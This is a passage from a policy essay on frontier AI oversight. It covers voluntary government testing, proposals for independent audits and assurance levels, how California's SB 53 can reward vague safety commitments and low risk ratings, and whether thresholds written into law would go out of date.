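Government institutes can give a second opinion on a developer's rating without charging a fee. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both tested GPT-5.3-Codex. They have security expertise and, unlike most private reviewers, may have access to classified information about weapons and attackers. But they test by agreement with the developer, and neither seems to have the power to change a tier or stop a release.

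The United States expanded this kind of testing in 2026 but kept it voluntary. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a new order, signed on 2 June 2026, set up voluntary reviews of "covered frontier models" before release.

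In August the White House met the leading developers to clear up confusion about how it would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the resulting rules, which annoyed smaller AI companies. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them. It is harder to see why the criteria should be secret. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the government agreed with a developer's rating, or was even consulted about it.

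### Proposals for independent audits

California and New York both considered requiring outside checks. A draft of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have required large developers to have a yearly third-party audit starting in 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists a third-party review of the safety plan among the original RAISE Act's main requirements. Neither requirement seems to be in the final laws.

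The most developed proposal comes from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. AVERI recommends the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the second level as an early goal for the leading ones.

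These levels would help readers because the word "audited" can describe very different work. METR's November assessment of Anthropic would probably fall at one of the lower levels of AVERI's scale because it relied on the company's own records, even though few outsiders have examined a developer so closely. An accord auditor who spent a week reading policy documents might not qualify for even the lowest level.

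An assurance level indicates how thorough an audit was, but whether the audit covers the rating depends on its scope. To check a tier, an auditor needs the full test results, the details of the elicitation and the committee's reasons for its decision. The auditor also needs the right to publish a disagreement, because the company can ignore a private objection. Desai adds that the requirements should suit smaller developers, who might otherwise be unable to afford an audit.

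### How the law can reward vague promises

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less, or words its promises more vaguely, takes on less legal risk. Suppose two developers' models each triple novices' scores in a biological planning trial. One developer has promised to add safeguards if its model multiplies scores by more than 2.8, a rule outsiders can check. The other has promised to add them if its model gives "significant" help. The first must add the safeguards or break the law, while the second can decide in good faith that the help was not significant.

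A low rating can also make a developer harder to challenge. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting a required safeguard from GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had rated the model High as a precaution. If OpenAI had rated it lower, the safeguard would not have been required, and The Midas Project would have had to dispute the rating itself, which is a matter of judgment.

SB 53 also lets a developer make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication is useful because it makes the change visible, but the law does not require a good justification. A month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The timing is consistent with an incentive to loosen the framework, but it is weak evidence because the company had other reasons to want more freedom.

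The fines are probably too small to change many ratings. The self-interested developer from the earlier example has a C of $50 million, an L of $100 million and a cut-off of 33%. If under-rating also always brought a $1 million fine, the cut-off would be 50 / 151, which is still about 33%. A one-in-ten chance of a $900 million European fine would add $90 million to the expected loss and lower the cut-off to 50 / 240, or about 21%, which is still far above the public's 1%.

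OpenAI acted against this incentive when it rated Astra Critical eight months after SB 53 took effect, because the rating created more duties that it could be accused of neglecting. Reputation, fear of an accident and the views of its own staff probably mattered more than a possible $1 million fine. The incentive could become stronger if courts treat frameworks as evidence in larger cases. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California already accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, and lawyers at other companies may conclude that they should put fewer policies in writing.

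### Would thresholds written into law go out of date?

A legislature could stop companies from benefiting from vague commitments by setting minimum thresholds that apply whatever a company has promised. Critics usually object that such thresholds would soon be obsolete, and recent experience supports this objection. Models have saturated several of Anthropic's tests, and the company reworded its threshold for automated AI research within months. A law passed in 2024 that relied on a particular test score might by now cover nearly every new model or none of the important ones.

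Out-of-date rules can be too strict or too lax. A threshold that every model exceeds forces developers to spend money on safeguards for harmless products, and one tied to an old test can let a company call a dangerous model compliant. Legislators also know less about the models than developers do, and might copy a threshold that the largest companies suggested for their own benefit.

But the objection applies more to tests than to the amount of harm a law is meant to prevent. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours has survived many changes in aircraft design because it restricts only how often a disaster may happen and lets engineers show how their designs meet it. A legislature could similarly set a maximum probability for harm of a given severity and let a regulator choose the tests. AI developers can't yet estimate such probabilities well, so at first the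 regulator would have to accept rough arguments. Even a rough limit would give members of a safety committee something specific to debate in public.

The existing laws allow some updating. The European Commission can change the computing limit without a new act of parliament, and New York's office can write rules. California's process is slower because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department will review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers each year from January 2027.

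A regulator that can change its rules quickly can also weaken them quickly, especially if it depends on the companies for expertise, as the FAA did with Boeing. The regulator could reduce that risk by publishing its reasons for each change and inviting objections, though this would slow the changes down.
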